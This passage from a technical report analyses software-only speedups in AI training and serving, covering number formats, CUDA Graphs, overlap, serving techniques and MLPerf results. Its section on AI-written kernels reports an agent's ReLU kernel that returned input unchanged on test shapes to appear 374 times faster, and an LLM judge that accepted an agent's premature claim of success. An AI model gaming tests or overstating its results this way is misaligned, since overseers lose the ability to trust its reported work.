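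If the same block also contained 24, the scale factor would have to be 4. The 1.5 would then come back as 2 and the three smaller numbers as 0. Smaller blocks limit this damage because an outlier affects fewer neighbors. NVFP4 has a scale factor for every 16 numbers and MXFP4 for every 32. *MpFA* (2026), which presents low-precision attention kernels for Blackwell, uses NVFP4 because its blocks and scales suit the numbers in attention better. NVFP4 takes slightly more space, since an eight-bit scale factor for every 16 numbers brings the average to 4.5 bits per number.

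Scale factors also help in FP8. Shah and colleagues gave each block its own scale factor and mixed the entries of the queries and keys to spread out outliers. In a test with outliers, the error was 2.6 times lower than with a single scale factor per matrix.

Other safeguards keep the sensitive parts of training in larger formats. For GPT-3 in 2023, NVIDIA decided layer by layer where to use FP8. For RetinaNet, an object-detection model, it kept a 32-bit master copy of the weights because 16-bit rounding could erase small updates. The model itself used 16-bit weights, which removed repeated conversions between formats and made training 10% faster.

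Precision can also change during a run. In November 2025, NVIDIA trained its language models mostly in NVFP4 but ran the last few iterations in FP8, a step it calls "healing". Rounding errors probably matter more at that stage, when the remaining improvements are small.

NVIDIA has published two measurements of the speedup from FP8 attention alone. Fine-tuning Llama 2 70B on eight GPUs became 15% faster in June 2024, and training Llama 3.1 8B became 5% faster in November 2025. These are the company's own before-and-after comparisons, and both runs still met the test's accuracy target with FP8 attention.

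### Why doubling a kernel's speed rarely doubles the whole

Amdahl's law gives the effect of a faster kernel on a whole job. If the kernel took a share *p* of the original running time and becomes *s* times as fast, then:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

Doubling the speed of a kernel that takes 20% of a job's running time makes the job 1 ÷ (0.8 + 0.1) = 1.11 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast kernel would make the job only 1.25 times as fast.

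A faster attention kernel speeds up training more when the texts are longer. FlashAttention-2 is about twice as fast as the first version, but in Dao's measurements it raised the training speed of a model with 1.3 billion weights by only 4% on texts of about 2,000 tokens, compared with 29% on texts of 8,000 tokens. The number of attention scores grows with the square of the text's length, so attention takes up a larger share of the training time for long texts.

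Google DeepMind (2025) reports that its AlphaEvolve system found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication in Gemini, Google's main language model. This sped up the kernel by 23% and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

The last column below applies Amdahl's law in reverse, using the two published speedups to estimate the share of the running time that a kernel used to take.

| Change | Kernel speedup | Overall speedup | Implied earlier share |
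|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention-2, 2,000-token texts | about 2 | 1.04 | 7% |
| FlashAttention-2, 8,000-token texts | about 2 | 1.29 | 45% |
| FP8 attention, Llama 3.1 8B | up to 1.3 | 1.05 | at least 21% |
| AlphaEvolve's matrix kernel, Gemini | 1.23 | 1.01 | 5% |
| Random numbers, BERT | 4 | 1.04 | 5% |
| Expert selection, DeepSeek-V3 | 5 | at most 1.05 | at most 6% |

BERT training uses dropout, a technique that sets some of the model's internal numbers to zero at random. Generating the random numbers for dropout became a bottleneck only after NVIDIA fused the surrounding attention operations. NVIDIA then split the random number generator's output into 8-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, which produced four times as many from the same work.

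In DeepSeek-V3, one kernel selects which parts of the model, called experts, process each token. NVIDIA made this kernel five times as fast by fusing steps and switching from 64-bit to 32-bit arithmetic. The kernel contributed less than the overall gain of 5%, which also includes some related changes.

### Kernels written by AI systems

AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to a program, tests each version automatically and builds on the best ones. Besides the Gemini kernel, it sped up a FlashAttention kernel by up to 32.5%. Google DeepMind says AlphaEvolve shortened kernel optimization from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments.

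By March 2026, AI-written attention kernels were slightly faster than the best human-written ones on the B200. In *AVO*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) let a coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 work for seven days without human help. The agent explored more than 500 ideas and kept 40 successive versions. A version scored zero on any test where it gave wrong results. On causal attention, the final kernel was 0.4–3.5% faster than cuDNN 9.19.1 and 5.0–10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4. On non-causal attention, it was not measurably faster for shorter texts. The agent had access to FlashAttention-4's source code. The margins could be smaller on other settings, because Nvidia's researchers measured the final kernel on the same settings that the agent had optimized for. However, the agent adapted the kernel to another common form of attention in 30 minutes and kept most of its lead.

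More recent models need less guidance. In *JustGoal*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave a general coding agent, mostly running Claude Fable 5.1, little more than the goal of writing a kernel from scratch that was at least 1.2 times as fast as an existing one, without looking at its code. The researchers then checked and timed every kernel themselves on B200s. On eight of ten operations, the agent's kernels averaged 1.14 to 2.34 times the speed of the open-source libraries. They were about equal on one and reached only 0.77 times the speed of FlashAttention-4 on its forward pass.

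The agent wrote a separate kernel for each matrix shape, while a library has to cover many shapes, so these speedups probably overstate what a general replacement would achieve. The largest gains came in newer operations that human experts have spent less time on. The 2.34-times speedup was for Gated DeltaNet, a recent alternative to standard attention, and AVO's kernel for the same operation was up to 4.1 times as fast as an open-source one.

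The largest reported lead over FlashAttention-4 is in *Ask, Don't Equip* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026), whose kernels were on average 1.46 times as fast on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. On Hopper chips, they were on average 1.16 times as fast as FlashAttention-3. A coding agent wrote the kernels with some human help: a person asked it short questions when it stalled or reported that it had reached a limit. An earlier agent with many special tools but no such questions had got stuck at half the speed of FlashAttention-3. The new agent reached 1.13 times FlashAttention-3's speed on the same tests.

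On shapes taken from production systems, the speedup over FlashAttention-4 was only 1.10x. By Amdahl's law, if attention took 20% of a job's time, a 1.46x attention speedup would yield an overall gain of 7%, and a 1.10x speedup would yield 2%.

Correctness checks matter more with AI-written kernels because an agent may exploit a flaw in the test instead of finding a faster method. The *JustGoal* paper describes a kernel that GPT-5.5 wrote for ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The kernel returned its input unchanged whenever the input's shape matched one used in the test, so it appeared to be 374 times as fast.

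Oliaro and colleagues compared each candidate kernel's output with that of the original kernel and with a 32-bit calculation. The finished kernels passed in all 182 scenarios on Hopper and in every scenario that could run on Blackwell. The researchers also required the agent to meet its speed goal in every scenario, since it would otherwise raise the average by improving only the shapes it was already good at. In one case, a language model used to judge whether the agent had met its goal accepted a premature claim, and a person had to overrule it.

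## Less waiting between operations and between chips

Faster kernels shorten the time a chip spends calculating, but a chip is also idle for part of every job. It waits between kernels while the host processor prepares the next one, and when it needs data from other chips. Software can remove much of this idle time.

### A training step as a timeline

Suppose that many GPUs train a model together, each with its own copy of the weights and its own share of the examples. With invented times, one step takes 1,000 milliseconds (ms) on each GPU:

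- 0–700 ms: The GPU runs its examples forward through the model, then works backward to calculate the gradients, which indicate how to change each weight. Kernels run for 600 ms, and the gaps between them add up to 100 ms.
- 700–740 ms: It waits for slower GPUs to finish.
- 740–940 ms: The GPUs exchange their gradients and average them.
- 940–1,000 ms: Each GPU updates its weights.

### CUDA Graphs

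The host processor normally launches kernels one at a time. NVIDIA's *Quantitative Benefits* estimates the overhead at about 1–5 microseconds per launch, so 20,000 kernels at 5 microseconds each would account for the 100 ms of gaps. Long kernels hide this overhead because the host can prepare the next launch while the current kernel runs. Gaps appear when kernels finish faster than the host can launch them.

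CUDA Graphs, a feature of Nvidia's platform since CUDA 10 according to PyTorch, let software record a sequence of kernels once and start it all with a single command. The recording fixes the order of the kernels, the sizes of their inputs and the memory addresses they use. Programmers therefore have to remove every point where the host waits for a result from the GPU. They also have to store values that change, such as the learning rate, in GPU memory, because the graph would otherwise reuse the recorded value at every step.

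Graphs also make timing more even across GPUs. NVIDIA gives the typical variation as 5–20% without graphs and less than 2% with them. In the example, graphs might cut the gaps from 100 to 10 ms and the wait for slower GPUs from 40 to 10 ms. The step would then take 880 ms.

The measured gains below come from three NVIDIA guides to its MLPerf training entries: *GPT-3 175B*, *Llama 3.1 405B* and *Stable Diffusion v2*.

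| Test | System | Speedup from CUDA Graphs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B | 256 GPUs | 1.02 |
| GPT-3 175B | 11,616 GPUs | 1.03 |
| Llama 3.1 405B in FP8 | B200 or GB200 | none |
| Llama 3.1 405B in FP4 | 512 B200s | 1.15 |
| Llama 3.1 405B in FP4 | 512 GB200 GPUs | 1.54 |
| Llama 3.1 405B in FP4 | 512 GB300 GPUs | 1.79 |
| Stable Diffusion v2 | various | up to 1.58 |

The Llama results differ so much because the host can launch the next operation while an FP8 multiplication is still running, but an FP4 multiplication finishes before the host is ready. NVIDIA attributes the larger gains on the GB200 and GB300 to faster GPUs. The host processor probably matters too, since the B200 and GB200 have similar GPUs but different hosts.

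These figures also make it harder to separate the effect of number format from that of other software, because the speedup from one can depend on the other. On GB200 systems, CUDA Graphs would have given no speedup without FP4, and the move to FP4 would have given a much smaller one without CUDA Graphs.

Stable Diffusion v2, an image generator, has fewer than a billion weights, so launches take up a larger share of its training time. NVIDIA first recorded only the main network and removed nearly all the points where the host waited for the GPU, which made training 1.33 times as fast. Removing the remaining waits added another 9%, and then recording the entire step added another 9%.

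*PyGraph* (Ghosh, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) found that CUDA Graphs slow down many programs, partly because of extra data copying. MLPerf training is close to an ideal case for them because it repeats nearly the same step thousands of times.

Mixture-of-experts models were harder to record as CUDA Graphs because the number of tokens each expert receives changes from step to step. NVIDIA had extended CUDA Graphs to all its training tests by 2021, but it did not record full steps of a mixture-of-experts model until June 2026. To do so, it rewrote the kernels to read their input sizes from GPU memory instead of getting them from the host. The graphs also take up memory. The GB300 has enough, but a chip with less may have to recalculate some results or split the model further.

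AMD has an equivalent called HIP graphs. Its engineers have also sped up the host, as Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues (2025) describe in *Technical Dive into AMD's MLPerf Inference v5.1 Submission*. For image generation on the MI325X, they switched off a lock that lets only one thread of a Python program run at a time. This contributed significantly to a throughput gain of about 8%.

### Overlapping communication with arithmetic

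A GPU can exchange data with other GPUs while it calculates. The backward pass starts at the model's last layer, so the GPUs can begin averaging that layer's gradients while they work on earlier layers. With perfect overlap, calculation and communication together take as long as the slower of the two, instead of the sum of both times. Overlap can therefore at most double the speed, which happens when both take equally long.

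In the example, overlap might hide 170 of the 200 ms of communication. The gradients of the first layer become available last, so no arithmetic remains to run during their exchange. Communication also uses some of the chip's processors and memory bandwidth, which might add 20 ms to the arithmetic. The step falls from 880 to 730 ms.

Mixture-of-experts models need more communication because each mixture-of-experts layer sends every token to the GPUs that hold its experts and back again. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market with slower links. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), communication between machines would have taken about as long as the computation. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, pairs the forward pass of one small batch with the backward pass of another, so that the GPUs compute for one while they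 exchange data for the other. The report describes the communication as fully hidden behind computation, but the method reserves 20 of each GPU's 132 processors for communication.

For the June 2026 training round, NVIDIA hid nearly all of this communication in its own DeepSeek-V3 runs and gained 8%. An earlier version of its schedule required the host to launch too many kernels. CUDA Graphs solved that problem, so part of this gain also depends on them.

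Another kind of waiting comes from pipelines. When a model is too large for one GPU, engineers often divide its layers into stages on different GPUs and pass small batches from stage to stage. Later stages have no work at the start of a step, and earlier ones have none in the middle while they wait for gradients to return. In a standard schedule, each GPU is idle for:

(number of stages − 1) × (forward + backward time of one small batch)

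With 8 stages and 72 small batches, each stage is idle for 7 out of 79 time slots, or 9% of the step. NVIDIA used these numbers for Llama 3.1 405B on 512 GB200 GPUs, but gave each stage eight slices of the model, of about two layers each, instead of one large slice. A batch then reaches the last stage sooner, which in the ideal case cuts the idle share to about 1%.

The formula assumes that all stages take equally long. DeepSeek-V3 has lighter layers at the start and extra calculations at the end, so an even split by layers leaves some GPUs waiting for others. NVIDIA gained 4% by dividing the work more evenly and running one of the final calculations in FP8.

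### Distributed optimizers

The optimizer is the part of the training software that updates the weights. It stores several extra numbers for each weight, such as running averages of past gradients. In ordinary training with many copies of a model, every GPU stores all these numbers and makes the same update.

A distributed optimizer splits this work. In the method that *ZeRO* (2019) introduced, each of 64 GPUs stores the optimizer's numbers for one 64th of the weights, updates only those weights and then collects the rest from the other GPUs. The optimizer's numbers take up 12 of the 16 bytes that training needs per weight. For a model with 7.5 billion weights, the memory per GPU is:

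- without splitting: 7.5 billion × 16 bytes = 120 GB
- with splitting: 7.5 billion × (4 + 12 ÷ 64) bytes = 31.4 GB

*Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning* (2025) notes that the total amount of communication stays the same. Each GPU has to collect updated weights, but it now needs the averaged gradients for only its own share.

The direct gain is a shorter update, which might fall from 60 to 5 ms in the example. The freed memory can indirectly save more time, because the GPU may no longer need to recalculate results it previously had no room to store. NVIDIA's software also hides much of the time spent collecting weights by fetching the next layer's weights while the current layer runs.

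| Time per step (ms) | Original | With CUDA Graphs | Plus overlap | Plus distributed optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 600 | 600 | 620 | 620 |
| Gaps between kernels | 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Waiting for slower GPUs | 40 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Communication not hidden | 200 | 200 | 30 | 30 |
| Weight update | 60 | 60 | 60 | 5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 880 | 730 | 675 |

The finished step is 1.48 times as fast, although the arithmetic takes slightly longer. The percentage gain from each change depends on the order in which the changes are made. Saving 55 ms on the weight update makes the original step 6% faster but the 730 ms step 8% faster. Vendors' percentages for single changes therefore can't be compared unless we know which other changes were already in place.

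### Two phases of serving

A language model handles a request in two phases. The chip first reads the prompt, and it can process all of the prompt's tokens in one pass. It then generates the answer one token per pass, because each new token depends on the previous ones. The chip stores the attention keys and values for earlier tokens in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recalculate them on each pass.

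Arithmetic speed usually limits prompt reading, while memory bandwidth usually limits generation. *DistServe* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that a single 512-token prompt for a model with 13 billion weights nearly reaches the arithmetic limit of an A100.

Six software changes reduce waiting in one or both phases:

| Change | Delay it removes | Scenarios that benefit most |
|---|---|---|
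| Continuous batching | Waiting for the longest answer in a batch | Server and offline |
| Paged cache | Requests queuing for memory that others have reserved but not filled | Server and offline |
| Request balancing | Waiting for the chip with the most work | Offline and server |
| Separate chips for each phase | Answers pausing while the chip reads other users' prompts | Interactive and server |
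| Wide expert parallelism | Loading many experts' weights for only a few tokens each | Interactive |
| Multi-token prediction | Reading the model's weights again for every new token | Interactive |

### Keeping the batch full

Suppose a chip handles four requests as a fixed batch, and their answers are 100, 200, 300 and 1,000 tokens long. The batch takes 1,000 passes, each with room for four tokens, but the answers fill only 1,600 of the 4,000 slots. With continuous batching, the serving engine removes a request as soon as its answer is complete and replaces it with a new one before the next pass. New requests also start sooner, which helps meet the server scenario's limit on time to first token.

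The size of the KV cache limits how many requests fit in a batch. Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023) give the example of a model with 13 billion weights in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*. Each token takes up 800 kilobytes of cache, so a request of 2,048 tokens needs 1.6 gigabytes. An A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory has about 12 gigabytes left for the cache after loading the weights.

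Earlier serving engines reserved an unbroken block of memory for each request, large enough for the longest possible request. This would leave room for only seven requests at a time. If requests average 500 tokens, about 30 would fit if each took only the memory it needed. In the systems that Kwon and colleagues tested, only 20–38% of the cache memory held real tokens.

PagedAttention divides the key-value cache into small blocks that can lie anywhere in memory. A request gets a new block only when it has filled its last one, and the attention kernel looks up where each block is. vLLM, the serving engine built on PagedAttention, achieved 2–4 times the throughput of the best existing systems at the same latency. Paging is now common in serving engines, so recent comparisons usually include this gain in the baseline.

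### Balancing requests and separating the phases

To serve DeepSeek-R1, engineers often have each GPU compute attention for its own users while all the GPUs share the experts. NVIDIA's *ADP Balance Strategy* explains that the GPUs must then wait for the slowest one in every pass. If seven GPUs need 20 ms and an eighth needs 60 ms because it is processing a long prompt, the pass takes 60 ms and the GPUs are busy only 42% of the time on average.

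Distributing requests and tokens more evenly across GPUs can raise throughput considerably. yunruis (2025) reported a 45% gain from such a change to Nvidia's serving engine, on prompts of about 800 tokens and answers of about 3,650. Response times may rise slightly, probably because the scheduler can hold a prompt back until it fits better with the other GPUs' work. The delay doesn't matter in the offline scenario. Nvidia lists better balancing and faster kernels as the main sources of the GB300's gains on DeepSeek-R1 between September 2025 and April 2026, in both the offline and server scenarios.

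In the offline scenario, the software can also sort the requests in advance. The prompts in the Llama 3.1 405B test range from 476 to 19,988 tokens, and Arunachalam and colleagues ordered them so that each AMD GPU got a similar mix of lengths. NVIDIA's *DWDP* lets GPUs run without waiting for one another by having each GPU fetch the expert weights it lacks from neighboring GPUs. This raised output per GPU by 8.8% on a GB200 rack.

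Imbalance also arises within a single chip. When a new prompt joins a batch, every user whose answer is in progress has to wait for the longer pass. Disaggregated serving avoids this by reading prompts on some chips and generating answers on others. Zhong and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a 13-billion-weight model on A100s, where 90% of requests had to meet the latency limits:

- One GPU doing both jobs handles 1.6 requests per second.
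- A GPU that only reads prompts handles 5.6, and one that only generates answers handles 10.
- Two GPUs for prompts and one for answers therefore handle 10 requests per second, or 3.3 per GPU.

The calculation leaves out the transfer of the cache between GPUs. At 800 kilobytes per token, a 512-token prompt produces about 0.4 gigabytes of cache, which fast links can move with little delay. Without latency limits, most of the advantage disappears, because pauses in individual answers don't reduce total throughput much.

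Running prompt processing and generation on separate chips is not always best. Arunachalam and colleagues found that mixing the two phases in the same batch helped AMD's interactive results for Llama 2 70B. They didn't report a comparison with separate chips, so this doesn't contradict the *DistServe* result. According to vLLM (2026), the best ratio of prompt chips to generation chips for coding agents and similar uses changes with the number of simultaneous requests. An operator with unpredictable traffic may therefore gain less than a benchmark result suggests.

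### Spreading experts over more chips

DeepSeek-R1 has 256 experts in most of its layers and uses eight of them for each token. If eight GPUs share the model, each holds 32 experts per layer and may have to read the weights of nearly all of them, even when each expert has only a few tokens to process. With 32 GPUs, each GPU holds eight experts per layer, and each expert receives tokens from four times as many GPUs, so each read of its weights serves more tokens.

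NVIDIA's *Scaling Large MoE Models with Wide Expert Parallelism on NVL72* reports that, at 100 tokens per second for each user, running a model across 32 GPUs instead of 8 gives up to 1.8 times the throughput per GPU. This can be a software-only speedup, because an operator who already has 32 GPUs can switch from four copies of the model on eight GPUs each to one copy on all 32 without changing the hardware.

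The method depends on fast links because tokens must travel between more GPUs. Some experts receive many more tokens than others, so the software has to redistribute experts across GPUs to keep a few from delaying the rest. NVIDIA says that smaller models with fewer experts gain less, since the extra communication can outweigh the benefit.

### Predicting several tokens at once

When the batch is small, most of a chip's arithmetic circuits are unused while the chip reads the model's weights. Speculative decoding uses this spare capacity. A draft model that needs little compute predicts the next few tokens, and the full model then checks them all in one pass. *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* (2026) explains that the software discards the first token that fails the check and everything after it, so the method doesn't change the distribution of the full model's answers.

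DeepSeek-V3 includes a small module that predicts an additional token and can serve as the draft model. This version of the method is called multi-token prediction. The full model accepts 85–90% of the extra tokens, so each pass yields 1.85–1.9 tokens on average. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* reports a 1.8-fold speedup, slightly less than this because drafting also takes time.

NVIDIA drafted up to three extra tokens per pass for the interactive DeepSeek-R1 test in April 2026. If each draft token had an 80% chance of acceptance, given that the ones before it were accepted, the average yield would be:

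1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ = 2.95 tokens per pass

The full model would process four tokens in each pass to produce these 2.95, so it would do 36% more arithmetic per output token, not counting the draft model. If a pass took no longer than before, throughput would rise 2.95 times and the arithmetic done per second would rise fourfold. A gain in tokens per second therefore doesn't translate directly into a gain in FLOP/s, or vice versa. Utilization should count only the arithmetic for accepted tokens, since the rest doesn't produce useful output.

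In the offline scenario, large batches already keep the arithmetic circuits busy, so checking tokens that the software later discards would take time away from other requests and could reduce throughput.

### Power as a limit

Removing idle time can push a GPU to its power limit, because a GPU that calculates almost continuously uses more power. At that limit, the GPU lowers its clock frequency and calculates more slowly, so better scheduling saves less time than the idle time it removes.

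NVIDIA hit this limit in its GPT-3 run on 512 H100s, where shifting power from the cache to the processors gained 4%. At that size, the GPUs spent most of their time on matrix multiplication and relatively little on communication. The gain would probably be smaller on thousands of GPUs, where communication takes more of each step. A job that relies heavily on the cache could slow down.

This fits the definition of a software-only speedup because the chips, their number and their power budget were unchanged, and any H100 owner can apply the setting with one command. Calling it a software gain is still debatable, since none of the code that trains the model became more efficient. Raising the total power limit would not fit the definition, because the extra speed would require more electricity and cooling.

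Lowering a chip's maximum frequency can also improve performance. AMD capped the MI325X at 1,600 or 1,700 megahertz, depending on the model, because this gave the best performance in its September 2025 inference tests. The best setting differs between jobs, so a gain of this kind on one test is weak evidence of the chip's speed on another.

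## Training results on unchanged Nvidia chips

Nvidia adopted these techniques gradually, so its training results on a given chip kept improving after the chip's first MLPerf round. The best evidence for a large language model comes from the H100, which has four rounds of GPT-3 results from June 2023 to November 2024. Results for the GB200 and GB300 extend the evidence to late 2026, but a smaller number format probably accounts for part of their largest gains.

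### The H100's first six months

The H100 first appeared in MLPerf Training in November 2022, in the preview category. NVIDIA compared those results with its June 2023 entries on the same eight-H100 server. BERT training was 17% faster. The gains per chip were 8.4% for ResNet-50, 8.2% for a medical imaging model and 6.1% for Mask R-CNN, an object-detection model. NVIDIA summarized these gains as "up to 17%", but half that was more typical.

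The gains NVIDIA reports for individual changes can be much larger than the overall gain on a test. For Mask R-CNN, it credits one change with a gain of more than 30% and another with almost 20%, but speed per chip rose by only 6.1%. Both changes reduced the load on the host processor. They probably helped most on the largest system, with 384 GPUs, where each GPU has little work per step and the host is more likely to delay it.

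### GPT-3 on 512 H100s

MLPerf added GPT-3 175B to its training tests in June 2023, and 512 H100s completed the test in 64.3 minutes. A year later, 512 H100s were 27% faster, which implies a time of about 51 minutes. NVIDIA put the speed at 904 teraFLOP/s per GPU.

Most of the arithmetic is in FP8, for which the H100's peak is 1,979 teraFLOP/s, twice the 16-bit figure. Utilization in June 2024 was therefore 904 ÷ 1,979, or 46%. Dividing 904 by 1.27 gives about 712 teraFLOP/s for the year before, or 36% utilization.

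In the table, only the 64.3 minutes and the 904 teraFLOP/s are published values. The rest follows from the reported speedups.

| Round | Speed, June 2023 = 1 | Minutes | TeraFLOP/s per GPU | Utilization (FP8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | 64.3 | 712 | 36% |
| November 2023 | about 1.1 | 58 | 780 | 40% |
| June 2024 | 1.27 | 51 | 904 | 46% |
| November 2024 | about 1.3 | 49 | 925 | 47% |

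These percentages slightly understate how well the software used the chips, because the matrix multiplications in attention still ran in 16-bit precision, where the H100's peak speed is half its 8-bit peak.

The last interval added very little. Nvidia reports that its November 2024 result, again on 512 H100s, was 1.3 times as fast as its first. Because the figures are rounded, the change since June could be anything from a 2% loss to a 6% gain, which is within the variation that chance can produce in a language-model test. Nvidia was still improving its software for the chip, and its matrix library gained more flexible tiling for Hopper in that round. But much of the new software was for Blackwell, which debuted in the same round. MLCommons then replaced GPT-3 with Llama 3.1 405B, so the series ends there.

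Fine-tuning results suggest that Hopper's progress resumed after the pause. Eight H100s took just over 28 minutes to fine-tune Llama 2 70B in June 2024 and 27.93 minutes in November, practically no change. The H200, which has the same processors and better memory, started at 24.7 minutes in June 2024. In June 2025 NVIDIA reported 21.84 minutes with newer software, a 13% speedup in a year, though MLCommons did not review that run.

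### Why Stable Diffusion gained 80%

Stable Diffusion v2 trained up to 80% faster in June 2024 than in November 2023 on the same numbers of H100s. According to VentureBeat (2024), GPT-3 training sped up by at most 20% over those seven months.

The image generator had more idle time to remove than GPT-3, because its short kernels often leave the GPU waiting for the host. CUDA Graphs alone made it up to 1.58 times as fast, and a distributed optimizer and better kernel selection could account for the remaining 14% or so. GPT-3's large matrix multiplications keep the GPU busy for longer, and Nvidia had already moved most of them to FP8 in its first entry.

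The size of a software gain also depends on the age of the test. The Stable Diffusion test was new in November 2023, so the baseline came from Nvidia's first attempt at it, even though the H100 had been in MLPerf for a year. A chip's software can therefore be mature for some models but not others, and a large gain on a new test is weak evidence of similar gains on older ones.

### A threefold faster record for the same chip time

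The record time for GPT-3 fell much faster than the time on 512 GPUs. It was 10.9 minutes on 3,584 H100s in June 2023 and 3.4 minutes on 11,616 a year later. Chip time, the number of GPUs multiplied by the minutes, hardly changed:

- 2023: 3,584 × 10.9 = 39,100 GPU-minutes
- 2024: 11,616 × 3.4 = 39,500 GPU-minutes

Both runs used about 650 GPU-hours, so renting the GPUs at a constant hourly price would have cost about the same for either. The larger run was 3.2 times as fast because it used 3.2 times as many chips.

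This seems to leave no room for the 27% software gain. It is there, but the larger system used it up. The chip times on 512 GPUs make this visible:

| Round | H100s | Minutes | GPU-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 512 | 64.3 | 32,900 |
| June 2023 | 3,584 | 10.9 | 39,100 |
| November 2023 | 10,752 | 3.92 | 42,100 |
| June 2024 | 512 | about 51 | 25,900 |
| June 2024 | 11,616 | 3.4 | 39,500 |

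With the 2023 software, going from 512 to 3,584 GPUs raised chip time by 19%. With the 2024 software, going from 512 to 11,616 raised it by 52%. Relative to 512 GPUs, the scaling efficiency of the record run therefore fell from 84% to 66%. The change in speed per chip between the two record runs is:

1.27 × 0.66 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 1.0

Nvidia produced the 2023 figure for 512 GPUs on its own system and the one for 3,584 GPUs with CoreWeave. The difference between the systems probably matters little, because runs with 768 GPUs took nearly the same time on both.

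Nvidia could instead have used the software gain to reduce total GPU time. If the full 27% gain had held at 3,584 GPUs, training with the 2024 software would have taken about 8.6 minutes and used 30,800 GPU-minutes, a fifth less than in 2023.

NVIDIA describes the scaling from 3,584 to 11,616 GPUs as "near-linear", but that comparison includes the software gain, as does the 93% efficiency figure for the November 2023 record.

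The two largest runs give a rough estimate of the software gain at full scale. Work per GPU-minute rose by about 7% between the November 2023 run on 10,752 GPUs and the June 2024 run on 11,616. On 512 GPUs, it rose by about 15% over the same months. The full-scale gain was smaller partly because the later run used 8% more chips and so lost slightly more to communication. Another reason may be the power setting, which added 4% at 512 GPUs but probably less at full scale.

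### Blackwell and the move to FP4

In June 2025, 512 GPUs in GB200 racks trained Llama 3.1 405B in 121.09 minutes. By November, NVIDIA could run the same test up to 1.4 times as fast on the same number of GPUs, which implies a time of about 85 minutes.

Performance per GPU rose by nearly the same amount, 42%, on systems with about 2,500 GPUs. NVIDIA also describes this as a 45% speedup, which includes the effect of using 2.6% more chips. The gains were similar at both system sizes, so they are unlikely to be due to luck, and the chip count changed little in either comparison.

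The 42% gain includes the move from FP8 to FP4, and utilization fell as speed rose. In June 2025, the 405B test reached up to 1,960 teraFLOP/s per GPU, or 39% of the GB200's FP8 peak of about 5,000. A 42% gain would bring that to about 2,780 teraFLOP/s, which is only 28% of the FP4 peak of about 10,000. Some of the arithmetic still ran in larger formats, and the faster matrix circuits did not speed up the host or the communication between chips.

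Utilization figures are hard to compare across formats, so the drop doesn't mean that the software got worse. It does show that FP4 training on Blackwell still had a lot of room for improvement at the end of 2025.

Lambda, a cloud company, ran a small test of FP4 alone. Its *MLPerf Training v5.1* reports that FP4 sped up training of Llama 3.1 8B on eight B200s by an average of 13% over ten trials, but the table shows FP4 as slower, at 99.21 minutes against 86.22 for FP8. The two columns are probably swapped, because 86.22 is 13% less than 99.21. Even so, the result is only a rough guide to the 405B model. FP4 probably helps that model more, because larger matrix multiplications take up more of its running time.

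Some of Nvidia's other best times didn't change between June and November 2025: 1.4 minutes for RetinaNet and 0.84 minutes for a graph neural network, which learns from data about connections between items. Nvidia may not have entered faster runs for these tests, but companies naturally describe the tests that improved, and the 42% gain doesn't represent the whole suite.

### Gains in 2026

The June 2026 round provides several comparisons on unchanged Blackwell chips. The later times come from Wccftech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Sweeps Every MLPerf 6.0 Benchmark With No Competition In Sight* (2026), which lists results by chip and chip count but does not name the submitters.

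| Test | GPUs | Earlier time (minutes) | June 2026 (minutes) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B fine-tuning | 8 GB200 | 11.14 (June 2025) | 7.86 | 1.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72 GB300 | 14.25 (November 2025) | 11.59 | 1.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 512 GB300 | 5.2 (November 2025) | 4.64 | 1.12 |
| Llama 2 70B fine-tuning | 512 GB300 | 0.40 (November 2025) | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The GB200's 1.42x speedup covers a full year, and its baseline predates Nvidia's switch to FP4. Nvidia had already achieved some of this speedup when it published the baseline, since a rerun with newer software in June 2025 took 10.34 minutes, 8% faster than the official result. The remaining factor of about 1.3 probably includes gains from FP4.

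The 512-GPU result for Llama 3.1 8B is a better measure of software improvements other than FP4, because Nvidia's November entry already used it. Performance improved by 12% in seven months, more slowly than the H100's did on GPT-3 early on. Fine-tuning on 512 GPUs shows no gain, but the run lasts only 24 seconds, so start-up delays and the intervals between accuracy checks may matter more than chip speed.

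The 72-GPU comparison uses Lambda's entries on the same system in both rounds. Lambda's *MLPerf Training v6.0* says that training became 18.7% faster "purely" through software. That figure is the reduction in training time, equivalent to a 23% increase in speed. But in its statement to MLCommons, Lambda credited Nvidia's "latest hardware and software improvements".

Software remains the more likely explanation, since Lambda describes the system as unchanged. Four other submitters with a GB300 rack, including Nvidia, finished within 2.5% of Lambda's time, so the result doesn't depend on unusual skill at Lambda. But Lambda's November entry ran in FP8, and if its June entry used FP4, the new format could account for roughly half of the gain. Lambda lists the same PyTorch release, 25.09, for both rounds. If that is right, the improvement came from software on top of PyTorch, such as Nvidia's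 training library, or from the training recipe.

Microsoft Azure set a new Llama 3.1 405B training record in June 2026, finishing in 7.07 minutes on 8,192 GB200 GPUs, compared with 10 minutes on 5,120 in November. Chip time rose from 51,200 to 57,900 GPU-minutes, so the record alone doesn't show a software gain. Nvidia's own June entry with 5,120 of these GPUs would allow a fairer comparison, but NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* doesn't give its time.

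NVIDIA published its own before-and-after measurement of DeepSeek-V3 training on the GB300. Speed rose from 1,298 to 1,648 teraFLOP/s per GPU in three months, a factor of 1.27. This is not an MLPerf result, but it is consistent with the separate gains NVIDIA reports for its MLPerf software, which are 8%, 5%, 8% and 4% and multiply to 1.27. NVIDIA also lists faster FP8 attention without giving a percentage, so the combined gain should be slightly higher than 1.27.

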